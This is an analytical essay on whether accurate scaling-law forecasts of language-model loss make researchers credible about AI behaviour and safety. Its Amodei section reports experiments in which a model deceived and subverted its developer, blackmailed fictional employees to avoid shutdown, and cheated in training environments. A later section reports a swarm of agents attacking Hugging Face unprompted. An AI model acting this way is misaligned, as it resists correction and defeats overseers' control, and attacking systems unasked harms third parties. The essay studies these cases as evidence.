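# Does success with scaling laws make researchers credible about AI behavior and safety?

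## What scaling laws predict, and where prediction gets weaker

An AI scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that estimates a model's average prediction error from its size, the amount of text it learns from, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known laws for language models in January 2020, and much larger models have since followed the same general pattern. Some of those researchers now speak publicly about how AI systems will behave, how hard it will be to keep them doing what their developers intend, and how dangerous they are. Listeners often treat the forecasting record as a reason to believe these researchers on such matters, whether they are offering reassurance or warnings. How good a reason this is depends first on what the laws forecast.

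Scaling laws forecast one quantity, the loss, but most people want to know about a model's capabilities or dispositions. Capabilities are what a model can do when someone tries it on a task, such as a mathematics problem. Dispositions are what it tends to do across situations, such as flattering, deceiving or staying within instructions. Forecasts get worse as one moves from loss to capabilities to the behavior of deployed models, and this decline is the *predictability gradient*.

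### Loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, measured in nats. If that probability was one half, the error is 0.69 nats; at one in ten, it is 2.30. *Training loss* is the average of these errors over the model's training text, and lower is better. In practice, researchers mostly compute it on text of the same kind held out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing. The OpenAI study just mentioned, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), used text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

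The law for computing power is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in the training run, counted in arithmetic operations. The last term, c, is the floor, the error that would remain however much computing power was used, because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect reader. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" can continue in many ways. The other term, aC^(−b), is the part of the error that more computing power reduces. The exponent b sets how fast this part shrinks, and a sets its initial size. To make a forecast, researchers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, find the values of a, b and c that fit best, and calculate L for a much larger C. If they subtract the floor from each loss and plot the results against C on logarithmic axes, the points should lie close to a straight line with slope −b.

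Kaplan and his co-authors fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for computing power and used no floor term. On that fit, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 nats would fall to about 2.67. A hundred times the computing power multiplies the loss by 0.79, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Because the gains are steady but very expensive, an accurate forecast is clearly useful to a company about to pay for a large training run.

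A formula without a floor cannot hold forever, since it lets the loss fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends had to level off. They estimated that their equations would start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Later forecasters added a floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the effect on Pythia, a public family of language models. A law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding the floor cut the average error on held-out models from about 22% to about 6% in one version of the family and to about 10% in the other.

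The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of the final loss of GPT-4, a model released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor term to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly on the fitted curve.

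That result is impressive, but outsiders can't fully check it. OpenAI announced the forecast and the outcome together, so nobody outside the company can tell how many other forecasts it made. OpenAI also didn't disclose the model's size or computing power, and its chart sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so outsiders can't redo the fit.

Delphi, an open set of training runs from the Marin project, provides a more recent test that is easier to check. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes 81 small runs for fitting and seven large ones for verifying the extrapolation. The largest run used 333 times the computing power of the largest small one. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's advance forecast was off by an average of 0.0182 nats over the seven large runs, which amounts to misjudging the probability of a typical next token by a factor of about 1.02. A standard formula fitted to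 the same small runs missed by 0.149 nats, roughly eight times as much. The accuracy of a forecast evidently depends on who does the fitting as well as on the regularity in the data.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated badly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. A good loss forecast therefore depends on a lot of careful engineering, and it assumes that the large run will be as well tuned as the small ones were.

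Research on loss also includes a well-known mistake. In 2020 Kaplan's team concluded that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models and only a little on more text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, so the language models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. Loss did fall along a smooth curve, as Kaplan's team had said, but their advice was wrong, and following it wasted computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope changes from one experimental regime to another. Kaplan's team also wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

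Loss is about as predictable as anything in the field. Researchers who train models consistently and fit the scaling curve carefully can closely predict the loss of models trained with hundreds or thousands of times more computing power.

### Capabilities

OpenAI also tried to forecast what GPT-4 would be able to do. Before training ended, it registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was very accurate for the group of problems OpenAI chose to publish and almost as good for the other five groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and it could only fit a curve where small models sometimes found a solution, because a trend can't be extrapolated from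 pass rates of practically zero.

Many of the abilities that people care about show no clear trend in smaller models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which an ability appeared late and improved quickly. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. A forecaster who had seen only the models below 6 billion parameters would have had no trend in addition to fit, even though the models' loss had been falling smoothly.

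Both things can be true because a single task is a tiny slice of everything a model predicts. Ganguli and his co-authors compare it to the weather, where a season's average temperature is much easier to forecast than the temperature on one particular day. A small change in average error can also produce a large change in results when a task has many steps. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of a task with 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. A model that is 99.9% reliable at each step finishes the task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.99% reliable finishes it 90% of the time.

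In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how multiple-choice scoring makes performance harder to predict. They first measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a set of hard science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the wrong answers on offer, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it again. Predictability falls because the score also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. For example, if a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 8% to 25%, it now gets the question wrong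 despite giving the correct answer a higher probability than before.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested its models. They judged that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Of the other 28, some got worse as loss fell, some improved and then got worse, some were too noisy to read or showed no trend, and two jumped suddenly.

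The 39% figure is uncertain because the three researchers sorted the plots by eye, without a numerical threshold for "predictable". Robertson (2025) raised this objection in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* and gave the same 46 plots to an AI model with differently worded instructions. The model judged 3 plots predictable under the strictest wording and 30 in the most lenient run. These counts deserve little weight because they come from a blog post that used an AI model as the judge, but the objection holds without them. In no run did the model judge predictable any of the 13 tasks that the original study had labelled as trendless or as getting worse. Even on the most generous count, about a third of the tasks had no trend that a forecaster could use.

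Methods are also improving. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports forecasts of test accuracy that were within 3 percentage points of the actual results on average, for models with up to 6.7 times the computing power of those in the fit. The forecasts used only runs whose accuracy was already at least 5 points above chance, so they provide little evidence about abilities that have yet to appear. The factor of 6.7 is also much smaller than the factor of 10,000 in OpenAI's loss forecast.

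Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network that uses the first 20% of a training run to predict the model's accuracy over the rest. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual fixed formula, which converts loss into accuracy. The researchers gave the formula the true future loss, so none of its error came from forecasting the loss.

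In the same study, most of the improvement came from giving the network the accuracy results so far. Adding the average loss brought no further benefit, but adding the separate errors on individual tokens brought some. Hu and his co-authors conclude that averaging discards information a forecaster could use. They take the result as a sign that the weakness of earlier methods was never fundamental. That may well be so, and Lourie and colleagues had limited their verdict to current practice. But the new method has been tested only on small open models and on tasks with a fixed set of answers. It also forecasts the rest of a run already under way, which is easier than predicting the model's abilities before the run begins.

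Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that often share a name. The weak claim is that loss falls with computing power along a curve of a certain shape, which anyone can test by training a larger model. The strong claim is that new abilities will appear as the loss falls. They argue that nobody can refute the strong claim unless its supporters say which abilities will appear and when. OpenAI's programming forecast shows that researchers can make a testable prediction about a particular task by naming the task and giving a number. The general expectation that larger models will be more capable has repeatedly proved correct, but it is much vaguer than a loss forecast.

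### Dispositions

Dispositions are hard to predict for a different reason, because they cannot be read off a loss curve. A capability at least leaves some trace in the loss, since a model that has learned to add will predict sums better.

One reason is that loss averages equally over every token of a huge body of text, whereas a disposition shows itself in only a few situations. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a million comes from a situation in which a speaker could deceive the person he works for. If a model's error on those tokens shifted by 5 nats, a large change, the overall loss would move by only 0.000005 nats. The Delphi team's excellent forecast was off by more than 3,000 times that amount. The text also contains both honest speakers and liars, and a model lowers its loss by predicting both well, so a low loss doesn't show how the model will act when someone uses it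 as an assistant.

The other reason is that developers keep training a model after the stage that the loss forecast covers. GPT-4 first learned to predict text and then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI compared the model before and after this second stage on multiple-choice exams and found that the two versions did equally well on average. It also reports that the later training made the model more factual and better at keeping to the behavior that OpenAI wanted. Nobody could have predicted this change in behavior from the loss curve, because both versions shared the same curve and the change came from choices OpenAI made afterwards. Forecasting a model's dispositions therefore requires other measurements, which some researchers have begun to use.

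People who expect scaling to continue can accept all of this. In an Interconnects essay, the writer is confident that the next models' loss will fall as forecast, but finds it unclear how lower loss translates into AI systems' behavior.

The scaling-law researchers made the point early, too. Besides discussing sudden abilities such as addition, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that developers cannot know in advance what a large model will produce in response to open-ended requests, that some of this output may be harmful, and that developers may remain unaware of most of a model's abilities even after training it. Five of the ten people who signed the 2020 study that established the laws for language models also signed this paper. They include Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study, and Dario Amodei, who guided it. All three were at the AI company Anthropic by then. Ganguli and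 colleagues argued that predictable loss drives companies to build large models quickly, while the unpredictability of the same models' specific abilities and outputs makes it hard to foresee what will follow from deploying them. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned briefly, in the discussion at the end of the 2020 paper, that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

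## How the credit is carried over

Ganguli and his co-authors distinguished forecasting loss from forecasting behavior. In public debate, a speaker, an interviewer or a reader often mentions the success with scaling, and claims about behavior and danger follow. It matters who connects the two. A speaker who asks people to believe him because of his record is making a bad argument if the record doesn't bear on the claim. If he gives other reasons and his readers rely on the record anyway, the mistake is theirs, and his argument may still be good.

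A person's *track record* is their forecasts on questions that have since been settled, including the wrong ones. *Deference* is believing a claim because of who makes it rather than because of the reasons they give.

### Amodei on the risks of powerful AI

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Near the beginning he writes that he and his co-founders were "among the first to document and track" scaling laws, which he describes as the observation that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. The 2020 law was about loss alone, so he extends the record to capabilities before he discusses danger. Individual capabilities follow loss much less regularly than his description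 suggests.

He uses the extended record to argue that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential growth continues. He calls continued growth uncertain but supported by "a decade-long track record".

His argument about autonomy risks, the possibility that AI systems turn against people on their own initiative, relies instead on experiments. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude, the company's model, training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude responded to instructions from Anthropic employees with deception and subversion. When the researchers told Claude that they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other large developers often did the same. They also told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway,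 then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had decided that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that it should cheat because doing so would help them understand the environments.

Critics object that such experiments are artificial and practically push the model into misbehaving. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers might recognize only in hindsight. He adds that the cheating experiment used real production environments. A reader can follow this dispute and take a side without knowing anything about scaling laws.

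Amodei, one of the best-known scaling forecasters, also tells his readers to acknowledge uncertainty. "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes of the concerns he raises. He rejects both the view that AI systems can't become dangerous without someone telling them to and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He gives much the same reason for rejecting each, which is that AI behavior is hard to predict and that how models generalize from their training has repeatedly surprised the people who build them. He is therefore telling his readers that nobody can work out a model's dispositions from first principles.

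The same essay contains some of the clearest reassurance from a scaling researcher in 2026. Amodei thinks humanity has good odds if it acts decisively and carefully. He considers it realistic to train Claude within the year to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values and principles that Anthropic uses in training. He is optimistic that better training, methods for looking inside models, legislation and public disclosure of problems can together deal with autonomy risks.

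In arguing against the pessimists, he does claim a personal advantage. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out to be wrong. This credential, daily work with the models, is more relevant to their behavior than a loss forecast is. But if neat stories about AI often fail, that is also a reason to doubt the optimistic ones, including those told by people who build the systems.

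Fortune (2026) reported that headlines about the essay had focused on Amodei's blunt account of the risks, although he had been voicing the same concerns for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary in his newsletter, guessed that the essay's intended reader knew the basics, hadn't thought much about the subject and was "willing to listen given the source". Such a reader is already largely inclined to defer to Amodei, but it's hard to say how much of that willingness comes from scaling laws, because he also heads a large AI company.

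An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, used Amodei's authority for the opposite purpose. It criticized policymakers for rushing ahead with AI regulation and cited Amodei's "judicious and evidence-based approach" as a safeguard against acting too early. Amodei does warn against overreach, but he also writes that legislation is the only solution to the problem of careless AI companies. Someone who wants to borrow his credibility can therefore cite the essay in support of either more regulation or less.

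### Aschenbrenner and the trendlines

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting very rapid progress. In it he recalls the people who had seen this progress coming: "They were scoffed at, but all they did was trust the trendlines." He adds that the trendlines were right and points the reader to an interview with Amodei.

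The record Aschenbrenner praises mostly belongs to other people. He counts himself among a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, who understand what is coming, and he credits this group with correctly predicting the advances of the past few years. He therefore extends credit from one person to another as well as from one subject to another. He leaves open whether the group will also be right about the next few years.

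His forecast of computing power is based on numbers that other people can check. He counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Using public estimates for past models, he puts the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about half an order of magnitude a year. He adds about the same for better algorithms, and expects a total gain of three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. His step from computing power to a machine that can do an AI researcher's job is looser. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and extends the series. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's case for human-level AI by 2027 was built on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

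The chapter on aligning superhuman systems has no trendline. Aschenbrenner calls controlling such systems an unsolved technical problem. He believes it can be solved, but warns that things could easily go wrong if AI improves very quickly. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people who can tell good answers from bad ones, so it will stop working when models do things that people can't follow.

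Part of his evidence that other methods might work comes from experiments he helped run at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The weak model stood in for people trying to supervise something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, the trained model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was clearly better than the weak model but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct answers. The method worked much less well at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

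This was useful early research, but it was a single set of experiments on a stand-in for the real problem. The forecast of computing power extended a trend that had lasted a decade. There was no comparable trend to extend for the alignment of superhuman systems, because no such systems existed to measure.

The trendlines made the strongest impression on some readers. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), put "Trust the trendlines" first in a list of ten takeaways, though it also warned that Aschenbrenner relied on a lot of speculation and projection. *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter's later review of the essay, credits his advice to trust them with "a remarkable track record". The praise is fair for his chapters on computing power and capabilities. It doesn't support his chapter on alignment, although a reader impressed by the earlier chapters may well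 trust that one too.

### Interviews and later warnings

Interviewers can also mention a researcher's record. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, introduced Amodei in March 2025 as someone who had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to a transcript on Singju Post (2025). An interviewer who introduces a guest this way presents him as worth hearing without specifying on which subjects.

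*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from early 2026, shows the change of subject more fully. Patel opened by asking what had changed in the three years since he and Amodei last talked. Amodei answered that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted the specific direction that coding took. Patel pointed out that the earlier trends in loss had been public, but that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Amodei replied that he still held his hypothesis from 2017 that a few ingredients, such as computing power and broad data, matter far more than clever methods. He said that scores on mathematics contests were now rising steadily with the logarithm of training time. He also remembered giving scaling only about a 50% chance when he first saw it in 2019.

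Much later, Patel asked about Claude's values. Amodei said that Anthropic teaches the model principles instead of lists of rules because it has found that principles make its behavior more consistent. He called this a practical and empirical matter and didn't derive it from the scaling hypothesis. When Patel asked how the world could stay stable with many misaligned AI systems, Amodei said that it would eventually need new forms of governance, and admitted that he didn't know what they should be. Neither man suggested that the scaling record answered these questions. But a listener to the whole interview hears the same person discuss both subjects, and could easily miss how much his evidence changes between them.

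The most direct appeal to the record came in June 2026, when Amodei warned that AI was moving much faster than legislation. He wrote of responsible developers' position over the preceding years, "We could see clearly where the exponential was going." Congress can take several years to act, and he argued that if the scaling laws held for only another year or two, they would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

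In this case the speaker cites his own foresight, and he is justified in doing so for part of his argument, because a record of forecasting AI progress is relevant to how much time legislators have. But the case for urgency also depends on what the predicted systems would do and how people would use them, and a forecast of progress does not settle either question.

Not every claim by a prominent AI researcher appeals to success in forecasting. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published a hopeful assessment, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), in January 2026. He bases his optimism instead on automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave in an invented situation and a third judges the result. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were better aligned than those it released in May. Leike calls the measure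 very imperfect and adds that current models are the easy case, because people can still read and understand what they produce.

Leike even reports a forecast that went wrong. Earlier in 2025 he was worried enough about misbehaving models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". This miss is better evidence about his reliability on alignment than a successful loss forecast would be, because the memo was about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a reply to this kind of optimism, quotes Leike's own reminder that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet.

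Amodei's call to slow down also rests mainly on other evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says two things convinced him. One was that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

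That warning combines a forecast about capabilities with an assumption about dispositions. Amodei imagines a swarm that is more capable than the one in the incident but about equally misaligned. His experience with scaling may help him judge how quickly capabilities will grow, but not whether misalignment will stay the same, get worse or respond to better training. The incident is evidence that agents can behave this way, and everyone else can examine it too.

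Two months later, Amodei (2026) appealed to a different sort of record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He mentioned that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, and said that Anthropic's "track record" validates its strategy of building AI carefully while competing to lead the field. He meant the company's conduct, such as giving up revenue for the sake of its mission. This record may be a reason to trust Anthropic's intentions, but it doesn't contain predictions that anyone can score.

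### The inference in steps

When listeners do carry the credit over, their reasoning comes to something like this:

1. He forecast the loss accurately, years ahead, when others doubted it.
2. So he understands these systems.
3. So he can foresee their dispositions.
4. So his confidence about their dispositions is evidence that he is right.

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the forecaster understands the thing being forecast. An actuary can predict quite accurately how many of 100,000 sixty-year-olds will die next year without knowing what will kill any of them. Kaplan's team made useful predictions while admitting that it had no solid theoretical understanding of its scaling laws. People who train models for years learn much more about them than a curve, but the evidence for this is their years of work, and plenty of researchers who never published a scaling law have done the same work.

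The next step depends on an ambiguity in the word "understands". A researcher may understand how to train a model efficiently but have little idea what the trained model will do when it has a chance to deceive its user. Loss barely reflects such dispositions, and developers change them afterwards with further training. To infer that the researcher also understands how models will behave, a listener needs evidence that they have correctly predicted such dispositions before.

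A researcher's confidence in a claim is evidence for it only if that confidence depends on whether the claim is true. The *likelihood ratio* of an assertion is the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that he would make it if the claim is false. If a researcher would assure the public that a model was safe whether or not it was, the ratio is 1 and his assurance is not evidence of safety, however accurate his loss forecasts have been. Likewise, a warning is not evidence of danger if the researcher would give it in either case.

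None of the speakers above states the whole chain of reasoning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei states the success with scaling but none of the later steps. He comes close to denying that he can foresee dispositions, since he insists that they are hard to predict. Readers who believe his account of autonomy risks because of scaling laws have added the last three steps themselves, despite his warning. In the June essay, Amodei claims foresight about the technology's progress but doesn't state the step from progress to dispositions. Patel and Froman give the speaker's history and leave listeners to infer the rest.

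Aschenbrenner's case is odder, because his praise for the forecasters undermines the inference that they understood the systems especially well. If all they did was trust the trendlines, their success shows only that they were willing to believe a graph when other people weren't. That willingness is a virtue in a forecaster, and it is most useful where there is a trendline to follow.

His story also suggests a shorter argument, that because the people who scoffed at these forecasters turned out to be wrong, anyone who doubts them now is probably wrong too. This argument doesn't depend on the forecasters' understanding or dispositions. But the people who doubt a claim about alignment may not be the people who doubted scaling, and they may have different reasons. Amodei himself accepts that scaling will probably continue but rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, so having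 been right about scaling doesn't settle who is right about power-seeking.

### Why listeners make the connection

People who are impressed by one of a person's qualities tend to judge the others more favorably. Edward Thorndike named this the *halo effect* in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying army officers' ratings of their subordinates. The officers were supposed to judge each quality separately, but in one set of ratings, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's real qualities, and concluded that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced each rating.

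Correlations like these can't rule out that fitter men really were better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by showing 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm towards his students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students didn't notice that how much they liked him had affected these judgments, and many who saw the cold version believed that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. So someone who sincerely says they judged a claim about AI on its merits may be mistaken.

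In Thorndike's ratings and in the filmed interviews, people had little information beyond their impressions. *Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) gave its participants more. They learned how four other players, actually computer programs, answered political questions and how well they sorted geometric shapes into categories. Two players agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing. The participants then sorted shapes themselves for money and could choose whose answers to see.

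The participants had watched the players sort shapes, a task unrelated to politics. They still overestimated the skill of players who shared their political views, turned to them for advice too often and gave their answers too much weight. The researchers found the same pattern in a second group of participants.

These experiments are only partly like the case of AI forecasters. Sharing a participant's politics doesn't help a player sort shapes, while forecasting loss might have some connection with judging how models behave. So the experiments show that people give extra credit without first checking whether the reason for it is relevant, but not that listeners are wrong to give it to scaling researchers. Participants could also see at once whether a player had sorted a shape correctly, which most people who listen to AI researchers can't do. Someone who hears a claim about the dispositions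 of a future AI system may have to wait years to learn whether it was true, and until then the researcher's scaling record may be the only measure of accuracy they have seen.

The study by Marks and his co-authors also suggests that people can come to believe someone is competent because they already agree with him. If so, people who already fear AI will be inclined to bring up Amodei's scaling record when he warns of danger, and people who oppose regulation will find him most convincing when he urges restraint in regulating AI. Listeners can test themselves for this by asking whether the record would still seem relevant if a researcher with the same record had told them the opposite.

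## The case for giving these forecasters extra weight

Someone may trust a scaling forecaster on other subjects for reasons other than the halo effect. Hanania mentions the reason people hear most often in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, which is that the AI industry has been right about so much that everyone should take its predictions seriously. A fuller case has four parts, and they don't all support trusting the same people.

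### A record that goes beyond loss

The people who expected loss to keep falling generally also expected models to become much more capable. Panels of experts expected smaller gains and were too cautious.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

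This result is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the test's 15 hard problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one.

But the same thing happened on a different measure a few months later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four-fifths of the growth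 that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but in his view only a little. He says anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That's a generous standard, since it allows progress to take three times as long as a leader predicted. Even so, the leaders' errors look small next to the worst of the experts'. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians haven't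 yet validated the proof.

Todd had forecast faster progress than most people, but he had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who is not known for work on scaling laws, was one of the few who did predict it.

The panels' forecasts were too slow, but that doesn't show that people who extend trends get the speed right. The best evidence on that comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group didn't discover the scaling laws, but it reasons from the same kind of trend. It made many numerical predictions and later graded them publicly. For each one, it estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast.

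The group reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the overall figure for 2025 was about 0.65. At that speed, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The group expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

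Their grade for METR's time horizons depends on what counts as the forecast. Progress almost exactly matched a central run of their model but was 0.66 times as fast as the line they published, which contained an error.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, used 75% for his own forecast. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so Kokotajlo had expected faster progress than has occurred.

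After forecasting progress that was too fast, the same group now appears to have forecast progress that was much too slow. In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

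Naam questions what the trend measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messy. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI systems manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would suggest, and says the gap grew between June and October 2026. Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly correct, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd and most of the forecasters he examined hadn't expected large economic effects by now, so this isn't a failed prediction for them.

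Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is the boldest from a scaling company, and the date hasn't arrived yet. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the chance of that at around 6%, using his own definition.

A listener should therefore prefer a trend-follower to a typical expert panel on next year's test scores, but should expect the timing to be off, perhaps by 50%, and sometimes early, sometimes late. Trend-followers have a smaller advantage in predicting how much real work AI systems will do, where the data are newer and their forecasts have been worse.

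### From capability to danger

A model must be able to plan before it can carry out a harmful plan. A forecaster who can tell when models will be able to break into computer networks or help design a weapon knows something about when they could become dangerous, even without knowing anything about their dispositions. People who make this argument can fairly say that capability isn't separate from safety.

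How much of the safety question this settles is easier to see with numbers. The chance that a model causes some particular harm on its own initiative is

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if able and trying)

A capability forecast mostly informs the first term, the chance that a model can do something. If that chance is low, the forecast is nearly enough on its own to show that the behavior is unlikely. For example, if there is only a 3% chance that next year's models will be able to do something, the chance that they do it can't exceed 3%, however bad their dispositions are.

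A high first term constrains the risk much less. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the models will be able to do it, and a 50% chance that they would succeed if they tried. If there is a 1% chance that they try, the risk is 0.45%. If there is a 50% chance that they try, the risk is 22.5%, which is 50 times as high. Now suppose a trusted forecaster persuades a listener to raise his estimate that the models will be able to do it from 50% to 90%. If the other terms stay the same, his estimate of the risk should rise by a factor of 1.8. In this example, the risk estimate depends far more on the models' disposition to try than on the capability forecast.

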